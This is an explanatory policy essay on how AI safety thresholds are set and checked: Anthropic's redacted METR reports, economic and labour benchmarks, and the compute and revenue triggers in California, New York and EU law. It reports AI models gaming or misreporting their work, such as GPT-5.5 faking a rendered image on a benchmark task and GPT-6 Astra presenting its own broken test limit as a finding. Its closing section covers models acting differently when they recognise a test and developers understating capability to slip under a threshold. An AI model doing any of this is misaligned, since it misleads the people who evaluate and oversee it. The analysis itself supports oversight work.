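Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's reports, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

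Readers could therefore check the part of the case that rests on the index. dprkay did this with METR's published points, and nostalgebraist compared Anthropic's trend with OpenAI's on the public version. But METR's overall judgement also relied on other evidence, and METR said the public has to trust it "much more than would be ideal". Even the evaluators had trouble interpreting some of the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible readings.

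Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR recorded this explanation without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check, but called the details commercially sensitive. There is a safety argument for the redactions, since a description of exactly how AI sped up Anthropic's training might help rivals do the same, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to any particular redaction.

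The forecasts are the most serious gap, because Anthropic based its determination partly on them. METR saw some forecasts for a future model, but its work at the company ended on October 29 and its reports came out before the determination, so they do not assess it. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

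In the November 10 filing, Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that more reports would follow. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, it also promised more on overall trends in acceleration. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. By November 19, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing to build AI that can build itself.

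## Thresholds set by productivity and economic effects

Anthropic kept much of the evidence on its acceleration private, so outsiders could not check it. An economic threshold is attractive because figures on output, jobs and prices are public and no AI developer controls them. But these figures are published late and combine the effects of AI with those of everything else in the economy.

### Economic definitions of advanced AI

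OpenAI has defined its goal in economic terms since 2018. Its charter describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) traces the later history of this phrase in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The phrase is too loose to serve as a threshold. "Most" could refer to hours, wages or occupations, so a system that did all office work but couldn't lay bricks might meet the definition by one measure but not another. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best in their field.

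Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology lasted only until AGI, so the two companies needed a firmer definition of it. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that they had defined AGI as the point when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

The $100 billion figure is less precise than it looks, because it referred to an ability to make profits, which somebody would have had to forecast. Profit also depends on much more than what a system can do. If three competitors sold systems as good as OpenAI's, prices might fall close to running costs, and OpenAI might never make $100 billion. A far weaker product that made $10 a year in profit from each of a billion users would reach that total in ten years.

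In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032, and OpenAI (2026) wrote that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. With billions of dollars at stake, the companies had tried a profit figure and then a panel before settling on fixed dates. The clause governed licences and payments and did not call for safeguards.

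None of the company safety policies described so far uses a measured economic effect as a trigger. OpenAI mentions hundreds of billions of dollars in damage only to define the harm it wants to prevent. Anthropic's "factor of five" limits the price of AI labour, not its effect on the economy. Some laws set thresholds by revenue, user numbers or damage.

A policymaker who wanted an economic threshold would have to choose an indicator. Tests built from paid work provide evidence earlier than national output does, but they cover much less of the economy.

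### GDPval

Some tests of ability use tasks that people are paid to do, and OpenAI's GDPval is one of them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). From each sector, it selects about five occupations with the highest total wages among those that are mainly digital. An occupation counts as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency, are digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year.

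Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation grade a model by ranking its product against the human one without being told which is which. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 performed best, and graders judged 47.6% of its products to be as good as the professional's or better.

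A score of 50% would not quite mean parity, because ties count in the model's favour. A model that won 45 comparisons out of 100, lost 45 and tied 10 would score 55%. Two expert graders gave the same verdict only 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work more rigorously and gave it better scaffolding, its win rate rose by about five points. Differences of this size could easily determine whether a model reaches a 50% threshold.

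For current models, the testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval. It uses Elo ratings, which express how often one competitor should beat another. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 scored 1830. The 36-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 means that, on the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Opus 5.5's work about 55% of the time, and the two models' margins of error overlap.

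These ratings only compare models to one another, with one DeepSeek model fixed at 1600, so they don't show whether any model has overtaken the professionals. A policy would have to add a human reference point before it could use them. A company's new model can also rate lower than its previous one despite being better in other ways. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor on GDPval-AA, although it did better on several other tests of professional work.

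Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose a benchmark's fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as cybersecurity, biology, chip design and AI self-improvement. These fields are also much closer to the risks that safety policies address. Total wages are a poor guide to danger because some dangerous work, such as designing pathogens, employs very few people.

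### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It contains 240 projects in fields including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Most are past work that the researchers bought from freelancers. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects the agent completes successfully. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards.

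When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, from Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, more than sixteen times the best rate thirteen months earlier.

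Part of the earlier rise probably came from better elicitation. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise its work. Even so, the differences between models are large. Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many Remote Labor Index projects as Opus 5.5, but its GDPval-AA rating was slightly lower. Fable 5.2 would therefore count as a major advance or as no advance, depending on which benchmark a policy relied on.

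The automation rate also counts projects and ignores what they are worth. Mazeika and colleagues have a second measure, "autoflation", for how much AI lowers the cost of the whole set:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(cost(H), cost(AI)) / Σ cost(H)

Here cost(H) is the freelancer's price and cost(AI) is the cost of the cheapest AI system that succeeds, or infinity if none does. Suppose three projects are priced at $100, $200 and $2,700, and AI can do only the first two, for $10 each. The automation rate is 67%, but the total cost falls only from $3,000 to $2,720, or about 9%. The difference matters for this index because the average project costs $633, more than three times the median, so a few expensive projects account for much of the total cost.

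Scoring is laborious because automated judges are still unreliable. The Center for AI Safety built one that scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators scored it at 6.25%. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a room, but its actual 3D model was a shapeless mass. To catch this, an evaluator has to open the file in the right software, which AI judges still do badly.

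Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on benchmarks such as the Remote Labor Index and GDPval to correlate with real usefulness. They also warn that a high score would not imply that AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. For instance, the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need conversation with a client, and GDPval supplies all the context in the request.

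*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial of AI models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff. The best models met 65% of the standards Epoch AI would apply to an employee, but every task still counted as a failure because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented this as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.2 also fell short when Hong tested it the following month, despite its score of 41.3% on freelance projects.

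Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a model meets 65% of the standard, a person still has to find and fix its mistakes, but once it reliably meets all of it, the employer can hand the task over to the model. Economic effects may therefore arrive in jumps, even if ability improves smoothly.

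### Productivity trials

A productivity trial measures how much more people get done when they use AI for their own work. The best-known one is METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still thought it had sped them up.

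That trial used models from early 2025, and its result no longer describes current ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) on its follow-up trial found that more recent models do speed developers up, but METR also concluded that the method had become unreliable. Many developers were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. They had also started running several AI agents at once, which makes the time taken on each task a misleading measure.

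Suppose a developer needs four hours for a task without AI. With AI, she starts four such tasks together and finishes them all after six hours. She has done sixteen hours' work in six, so she is about 2.7 times as productive. But if the trial records six hours for each task, AI will seem to have made each one take 50% longer.

A company that had tied its safeguards to this kind of trial would now need a new indicator. METR is exploring alternatives, such as estimating time savings from the transcripts of coding agents. Trials are also weak evidence of how much faster a whole organisation works, because a developer who writes code twice as fast may just wait longer for a review.

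### Usage and employment

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI use is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Although usage is easy to count, the totals are hard to interpret because a firm that uses a chatbot to tidy emails and a firm that has AI do its accounts may both be counted as users.

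Estimates of how widely open models are used also depend on which users are counted. Carollo and colleagues cite polling and business data in which fewer than 6% of users rely on open-source models or the platforms associated with them. But open models' share has grown a lot on low-cost services that technically skilled customers tend to use. This matters for safety because people who run an open model themselves can use it without the developer's monitoring.

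Effects on jobs have been small and mixed. Carollo and colleagues see some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the change to come later. The economist Ilian Mihov sees no substantial effect yet. He thinks companies that blame AI for layoffs are mostly correcting for overhiring during and after the pandemic (quoted in 冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

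Mihov also gives the example of radiology. People once predicted that AI's ability to read scans would make radiologists useless, but hospitals now want more of them because each can handle many more images. A threshold based on job losses would therefore have missed AI's progress in radiology.

### National output

Harvard's Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, separates two ways in which AI can raise GDP. Companies spend money on AI, which adds to demand, and workers may produce more with it, which adds to supply. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated the first with the Federal Reserve's main economic model:

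| Source of demand | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centres and the stock market boom, so far | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data centres alone, end of 2028, if spending levels off | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data centres alone, end of 2028, if spending keeps growing | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

The effects are small for such a large building boom because the United States imports most of the equipment. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imports, which don't count towards US output.

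None of these figures includes any gain in productivity, though Furman thinks a small one has begun, with signs that are "debatable and not large". A threshold set on AI's contribution to GDP could therefore be met by construction work. If Wexcombe's government required safeguards once AI had added 0.7% to GDP, the contribution in the last row of the table would be enough, even if the new data centres had not yet produced anything useful. The same models would also have a larger measured effect on GDP in a country that made its own chips.

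A threshold on productivity would avoid that problem, but economists disagree about what the productivity data show. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the optimistic reading, that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and AI's benefits were starting to appear. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup probably reflects factors older than generative AI. In July, according to 冯, Furman credited AI with about half a percentage point of US productivity growth since 2019, a small part of the roughly 14% total (2.1% a year). Mihov found no sign of an AI miracle in the figures for 2024 and 2025, and calculated that the economy had become less efficient at using its workers and equipment in 2026.

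These experts are looking at the same economy, but their conclusions about AI's effect on productivity range from a sharp rise to no effect. If a policy set its threshold at a one-point gain in productivity from AI, whether the threshold had been met would depend heavily on which economist made the judgment.

### Why the effects trail ability

Adoption is the simplest cause of delay. Furman divides firms into three groups: most haven't really put AI to use, some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use it, and perhaps 10% have gained a lot. Say that this last group becomes 15% more productive, another 30% of firms become 3% less productive, and nothing changes for the rest. If all the firms are the same size, the average gain is

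0.10 × 15% − 0.30 × 3% = 0.6%

AI's effect on national productivity is tiny, although AI can already raise a firm's productivity by 15%. As other firms learn to use AI, the average gain could rise a great deal without any improvement in the models. Furman makes the same point and expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5% a year.

Firms also have to make complementary investments, such as new equipment, training and ways of organising work. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) gave the example of the electric dynamo. Factories had been built around one large engine that drove all the machinery through belts. Electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but manufacturers had to be willing to redesign their existing factories.

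Measured productivity can dip before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve, because a firm that spends a year reorganising pays the cost immediately and gets the benefit later. Prices can move long before productivity rises. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that the major AI firms committed about $300 billion to investment in 2025, and that the extra demand was already raising the prices of consumer electronics.

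Official statistics add a delay. The US government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, and revises it later. A change that began on January 1 would first appear in the data at the end of April. By then, at the pace METR reported in November 2026, the best models' time horizons would have doubled. Economists would need several more quarters to tell a trend from noise.

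Investment is a leading indicator of AI's economic effects. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter start from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology firms spent on capital projects in 2025. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so their spending reflects what they expect. In Wachter and Wachter's model, it implies a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. However, the spending is only evidence of what executives believe, and they may be wrong. Companies also invest for defensive reasons, such as fear of losing customers to a rival.

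### Dangers with no market

Even if economic statistics were available instantly, they would miss many of the dangers that safety policies cover. GDP measures what people buy and sell, which doesn't include an attack on a water plant. In Wexcombe's scenario, one amateur takes over the pumps using one copy of the model and perhaps a few hundred dollars' worth of computing. This doesn't require employers to adopt the model or factories to change, so the attack would affect the economy only through the damage it caused.

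A company could also use an unreleased model to make its AI researchers several times as productive, and for months national economic statistics might reflect little beyond its electricity bill and chip orders.

Economic measures can also raise false alarms. If AI took over most of the world's customer support, the effect on employment could be enormous, but the models might still be useless for building weapons. Protecting those models from theft by foreign spies would not help the people who had lost their jobs.

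### The case for economic measures

The best reason to collect economic data is that they record what AI does in practice. A benchmark can overstate ability because its tasks are more neatly defined than real work, or understate it because the testers chose poor tools. Customers who keep paying for AI and give it more of their work know from experience whether it is useful under real conditions. Patwardhan and colleagues regard adoption and growth figures as lagging indicators, but find them informative once available.

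Economic measures are also hard to saturate. National output has no maximum score, and it includes kinds of work that no test designer thought of. A benchmark such as the Remote Labor Index has only 240 projects, and at the recent pace of progress, models may soon complete most of them.

The delay in economic data matters less for some harms. If the concern is mass unemployment, the unemployment rate measures the harm itself, and a government that notices a rise after two quarters can still extend benefits or pay for retraining. The same delay would be too long after the release of a pathogen.

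Economic data could also give a company reason to re-examine its own determinations. Suppose Wexcombe concluded from its tests that its model could not do a junior accountant's job, and accounting firms that bought the model then stopped hiring juniors. The firms might have other reasons, as Mihov suspects of the technology companies, but Wexcombe would have good grounds to repeat the tests.

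## What laws use as triggers

Lawmakers already use one economic figure, a company's revenue, but mainly to decide which companies a law covers. They also have to decide what a model must be able to do before its developer must use stronger safeguards. California, New York and the EU use fixed numbers to determine which companies are covered and leave most decisions about safeguards to the companies.

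| Law | What brings a developer or model under it | What calls for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations of training compute, plus revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Thresholds the developer writes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two figures | Thresholds the developer writes |
| EU AI Act | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | Risk tiers the developer writes, if it follows the Code of Practice |

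### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

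SB 53 requires the framework to address catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

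This definition might not cover Wexcombe's water plants. An amateur who attacks one plant does about $10 million in damage, a hundredth of the required amount. A gang that attacks two hundred plants in one night does $2 billion, but the definition would apply only if a court treated the whole night as a single incident and the losses as damage to property. If the gang directed each step, the model might also have had too much human oversight to qualify.

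The $1 billion figure mostly applies to forecasts, as part of the definition of a risk. It works as an economic threshold only after a disaster, when the developer must report the incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it.

SB 53 lets large developers choose the level of ability at which safeguards begin. They must describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply protections based on the results. They can base a threshold on a test score, the ability to replace a professional or something else.

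### What becomes enforceable

A large developer must follow the framework it publishes. The penalty clause, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies only to large developers and lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is less than one day's revenue.

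A developer may also change its framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The attorney general can therefore sue a company for ignoring its own threshold, but has no obvious way to challenge the threshold as too high.

The first public dispute over compliance began a month after SB 53 took effect. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only for models with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently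 for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

OpenAI admitted that its framework was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

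The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. If the case reached court, the judge would have to decide what OpenAI had promised, not whether the model was dangerous. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thinks SB 53 requires very little, since it lets companies choose their own plan and change it as needed. But before SB 53, breaking a promise in a safety framework would mostly have brought OpenAI some bad publicity.

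### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter law. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. The law would have set this risk threshold instead of leaving it to companies, but someone would still have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

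Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed on changes with the legislature, and signed them in March 2026. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such ban. It uses California's figures for compute, revenue and catastrophic risk, and also requires large developers to write their own thresholds. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

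The original RAISE Act counted a company as a large developer if it had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced this spending test with the $500 million revenue test. A start-up that has spent $1 billion of its investors' money on training and has no revenue yet would have been a large developer under the original law, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework under the amended one.

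New York is still stricter than California in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, including further reporting requirements. Those requirements could give the state more information about how companies apply their thresholds, though the legislature did not explicitly give the office power to set thresholds.

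### The EU AI Act

Article 51 of the EU AI Act uses a capability threshold to decide which general-purpose models face extra duties. It covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. The Act presumes that a model meets it if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

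The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows it to argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The developer therefore has to argue for an exemption, whereas a Californian developer below the compute threshold doesn't have to show anything.

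The Commission can also designate a model whose training used less compute. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, level of autonomy, access to tools and number of registered users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. This criterion measures how far any harm could spread. A bookkeeping assistant could meet it without having dangerous capabilities, so the Commission has to weigh it against the others.

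Developers of the covered models can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other adequate means. Under the Code, a developer must set its own risk tiers for biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be above what the model can do now. The developer must also describe the protections each tier requires and add a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. It may proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

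CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers set their own level of acceptable risk, but argues that fixing the tiers in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance before a release. Developers can still update their frameworks, which weakens this protection. They must record how and why they made each change and give the Commission's AI Office the full text within five business days, so the regulator would be able to see an adjustment made just before a launch.

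The Code gives the AI Office more to examine than California's attorney general has. A developer must justify its tiers as well as follow them, and must estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Its report on each model must include test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The Commission's powers to request information, access models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office could therefore challenge a badly chosen tier, but it would still need its own view of where the tier should be.

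The Code also sets two capability comparisons itself instead of leaving them to companies. A developer can skip some of the work for a model that scores no higher than an already approved one on simple benchmarks, as long as nothing else suggests that it is riskier. And a model is exempt from the Code's security measures if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The second rule makes sense because a thief could download the better model instead. Each new open model can therefore remove the security requirement from weaker closed ones.

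### AI research and jobs

None of these laws uses the automation of AI research or job losses as a trigger. The Code comes closest, since it lists the capability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Developers have to consider that capability when they identify risks, but the Code doesn't specify a role or a rate of progress that would trigger safeguards. It also mentions economic security as an example of something a model could endanger, but no duty depends on employment figures.

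California's SB 53 doesn't count faster AI research as a catastrophic risk in itself, because its definition requires an incident that could kill people or destroy property. A company's threshold for AI research acceleration becomes enforceable under the law only if the company includes it in the framework it publishes under SB 53. A company that fears a fine could leave the threshold out and keep it in a separate, voluntary policy.

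### US federal action in 2026

The federal government has intervened more forcefully than either state, but has been less open about its criteria. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* called the result a licensing system in practice.

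According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to be able to do before the government intervenes, or whether officials have a written threshold. Without a public threshold, the government is free to act on a danger that nobody anticipated, but developers can't prepare safeguards in advance. Being able to prepare was the main attraction of if-then commitments.

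### Why legislators choose compute and revenue

A developer needs to know whether a law applies before it trains a model, and it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. It can, however, work out how much compute it is going to use. Suppose Wexcombe plans to run 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performs an average of 4 × 10^14 operations a second. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the total is

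20,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 6.9 × 10^25

The run will pass the EU's line on the fifteenth day and stay below California's. If Wexcombe then spends another 50 days on reinforcement learning with the same chips, the total reaches 1.04 × 10^26 and California's law applies too. Wexcombe can work this out when it books the chips. The Commission makes the same point in guidelines quoted by the news site PPC Land, noting that training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources".

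California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must aim for definitions that developers can apply early and easily, and that outsiders can verify. Revenue does well on all three criteria because accountants already calculate it. A threshold based on professional roles does badly, as Anthropic's staff survey showed.

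Revenue thresholds also spare small companies paperwork that only large ones can easily afford. That aim is reasonable, but a company's revenue indicates its ability to comply and has little to do with how dangerous its models are.

### What compute and revenue miss

As algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach the same abilities, so any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective. At the threefold yearly improvement in Anthropic's example, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Models with the same abilities would fall below California's threshold almost at once and below the EU's in a little over two years.

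The EU Act directs the Commission to amend its compute figure when necessary to account for better algorithms and hardware. Lowering the figure would cover efficient models, but also many weak ones trained with older methods. California's department must instead keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier" of AI development. If the leading companies use ten times as much compute in a few years, the department might recommend a higher figure, just as dangerous abilities become available to developers with less compute. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

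Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's output, is a quicker way to make the small model capable. It can acquire similar abilities with much less compute. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power, according to a summary on JD Supra, but the amended version has no such provision. A company that distilled a model using 5 × 10^24 operations could therefore stay below every compute threshold in these laws, though the Commission could still designate the model based on its benchmark results.

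Training compute also does not account for improvements made after training. Better tools and more computing time per question can raise a model's performance without increasing its training compute.

The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If Wexcombe earns $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, it doesn't become a large developer until January 2028. A company that keeps its best model for its own research may earn no revenue from it, even though this internal use is how AI would speed up AI research.

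Both states' laws cover internal use to some extent. A developer's status depends on training a model, so a company can't avoid the law by never releasing one. Large developers must include internal use in their frameworks and send the state a summary of their assessments of that use, by default every three months. But the summaries are confidential, and the public report on a model is due only when the developer makes the model available to others. A model like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 could therefore contribute to AI research for months without the public seeing an assessment that the law required.

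The EU combines a low compute threshold with a power to designate models that fall below it, which fixes some of the problems with compute triggers. But a regulator has to notice a model before designating it, and small models are easy to overlook. For most purposes, compute is better for deciding which models to examine closely than for measuring how dangerous they are.

### Shared measures of capability

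If companies write their own thresholds, developers with equally capable models may have to apply different safeguards. One proposal is for standards bodies to define capability levels that every developer would use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) describes a version with risk tiers, each covering systems with similar expected harm and carrying a specific set of protections. Defining an unacceptable level of risk would also force people to decide how much risk they are willing to take.

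For cyberattacks, a standards body might keep a private set of replica water plants, specify the tools and number of attempts each model gets, and publish a pass mark. Wexcombe and its competitors would all use the same test, so a regulator could compare their scores, and no company could redefine "significant help" after seeing its own. Such a standard would fit into current law. The Commission may add benchmarks and indicators to the AI Act's test for high-impact capabilities, and both states require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks.

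The main difficulty is that formal standards often take years to agree on, while models nearly saturated METR's enlarged task suite within a month. A pass mark could therefore be obsolete before any law referred to it. A standards body could publish new tasks without reopening the whole standard, but someone would have to decide whether they are as hard as the old ones, and that decision could move the threshold.

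With a common test, if the experts choose the wrong bottleneck for attacks on water plants, every company will miss the danger, whereas separate tests might let one of them notice it. Developers could also train on the tasks if they were published, but outsiders couldn't easily check them if they were kept private. Some thresholds would be hard to standardise. Much of the evidence on how fast Anthropic's research is progressing comes from internal records, and two companies may organise their research so differently that a single measure would mislead.

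Standards bodies are also a questionable choice for deciding how much danger the public should accept. Engineers can specify how to measure a model's success rate against a simulated pump controller, but whether a 20% success rate is tolerable depends on what people have to gain and lose. A legislature or regulator has a better claim to make that choice.

Standardising test methods would be easier than standardising the pass mark. Developers could agree to report details such as the success rate, the human baseline, the amount of elicitation and the version of the tools. The Code of Practice already requires much of this, including tests that others can reproduce. But METR found that scores can depend on the testing software. Until developers control for that, whether a model reaches a shared pass mark would depend partly on the software used to test it.

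## How each kind of threshold can be gamed

Gaming a threshold means changing whether a model is judged to have reached it without changing how dangerous the model is. A developer can do this through its choice of tests, baselines and dates. A model can do it by behaving differently when it recognises a test, and a policy's author can do it by rewriting the threshold as models approach it. Shared testing software would remove accidental differences between developers' scores, but a developer that wanted a particular result could still get it in other ways.

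None of this gaming requires dishonesty. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Writing about Anthropic's August risk report, thezvi remarks that a company is likely to manage what it knows it will measure. For example, testers with a launch in three weeks may not look very hard for a better prompt.

### Task thresholds

Developers usually want high benchmark scores, which attract customers. Near a task threshold they have the opposite incentive, because a low score lets them release a model without new safeguards. To get a low score, Wexcombe could test its model with a poor prompt, allow five attempts instead of twenty, or train the model to refuse anything that resembles its simulated pump controller. An attacker who phrased the request differently could still use most of the ability that the refusals hid.

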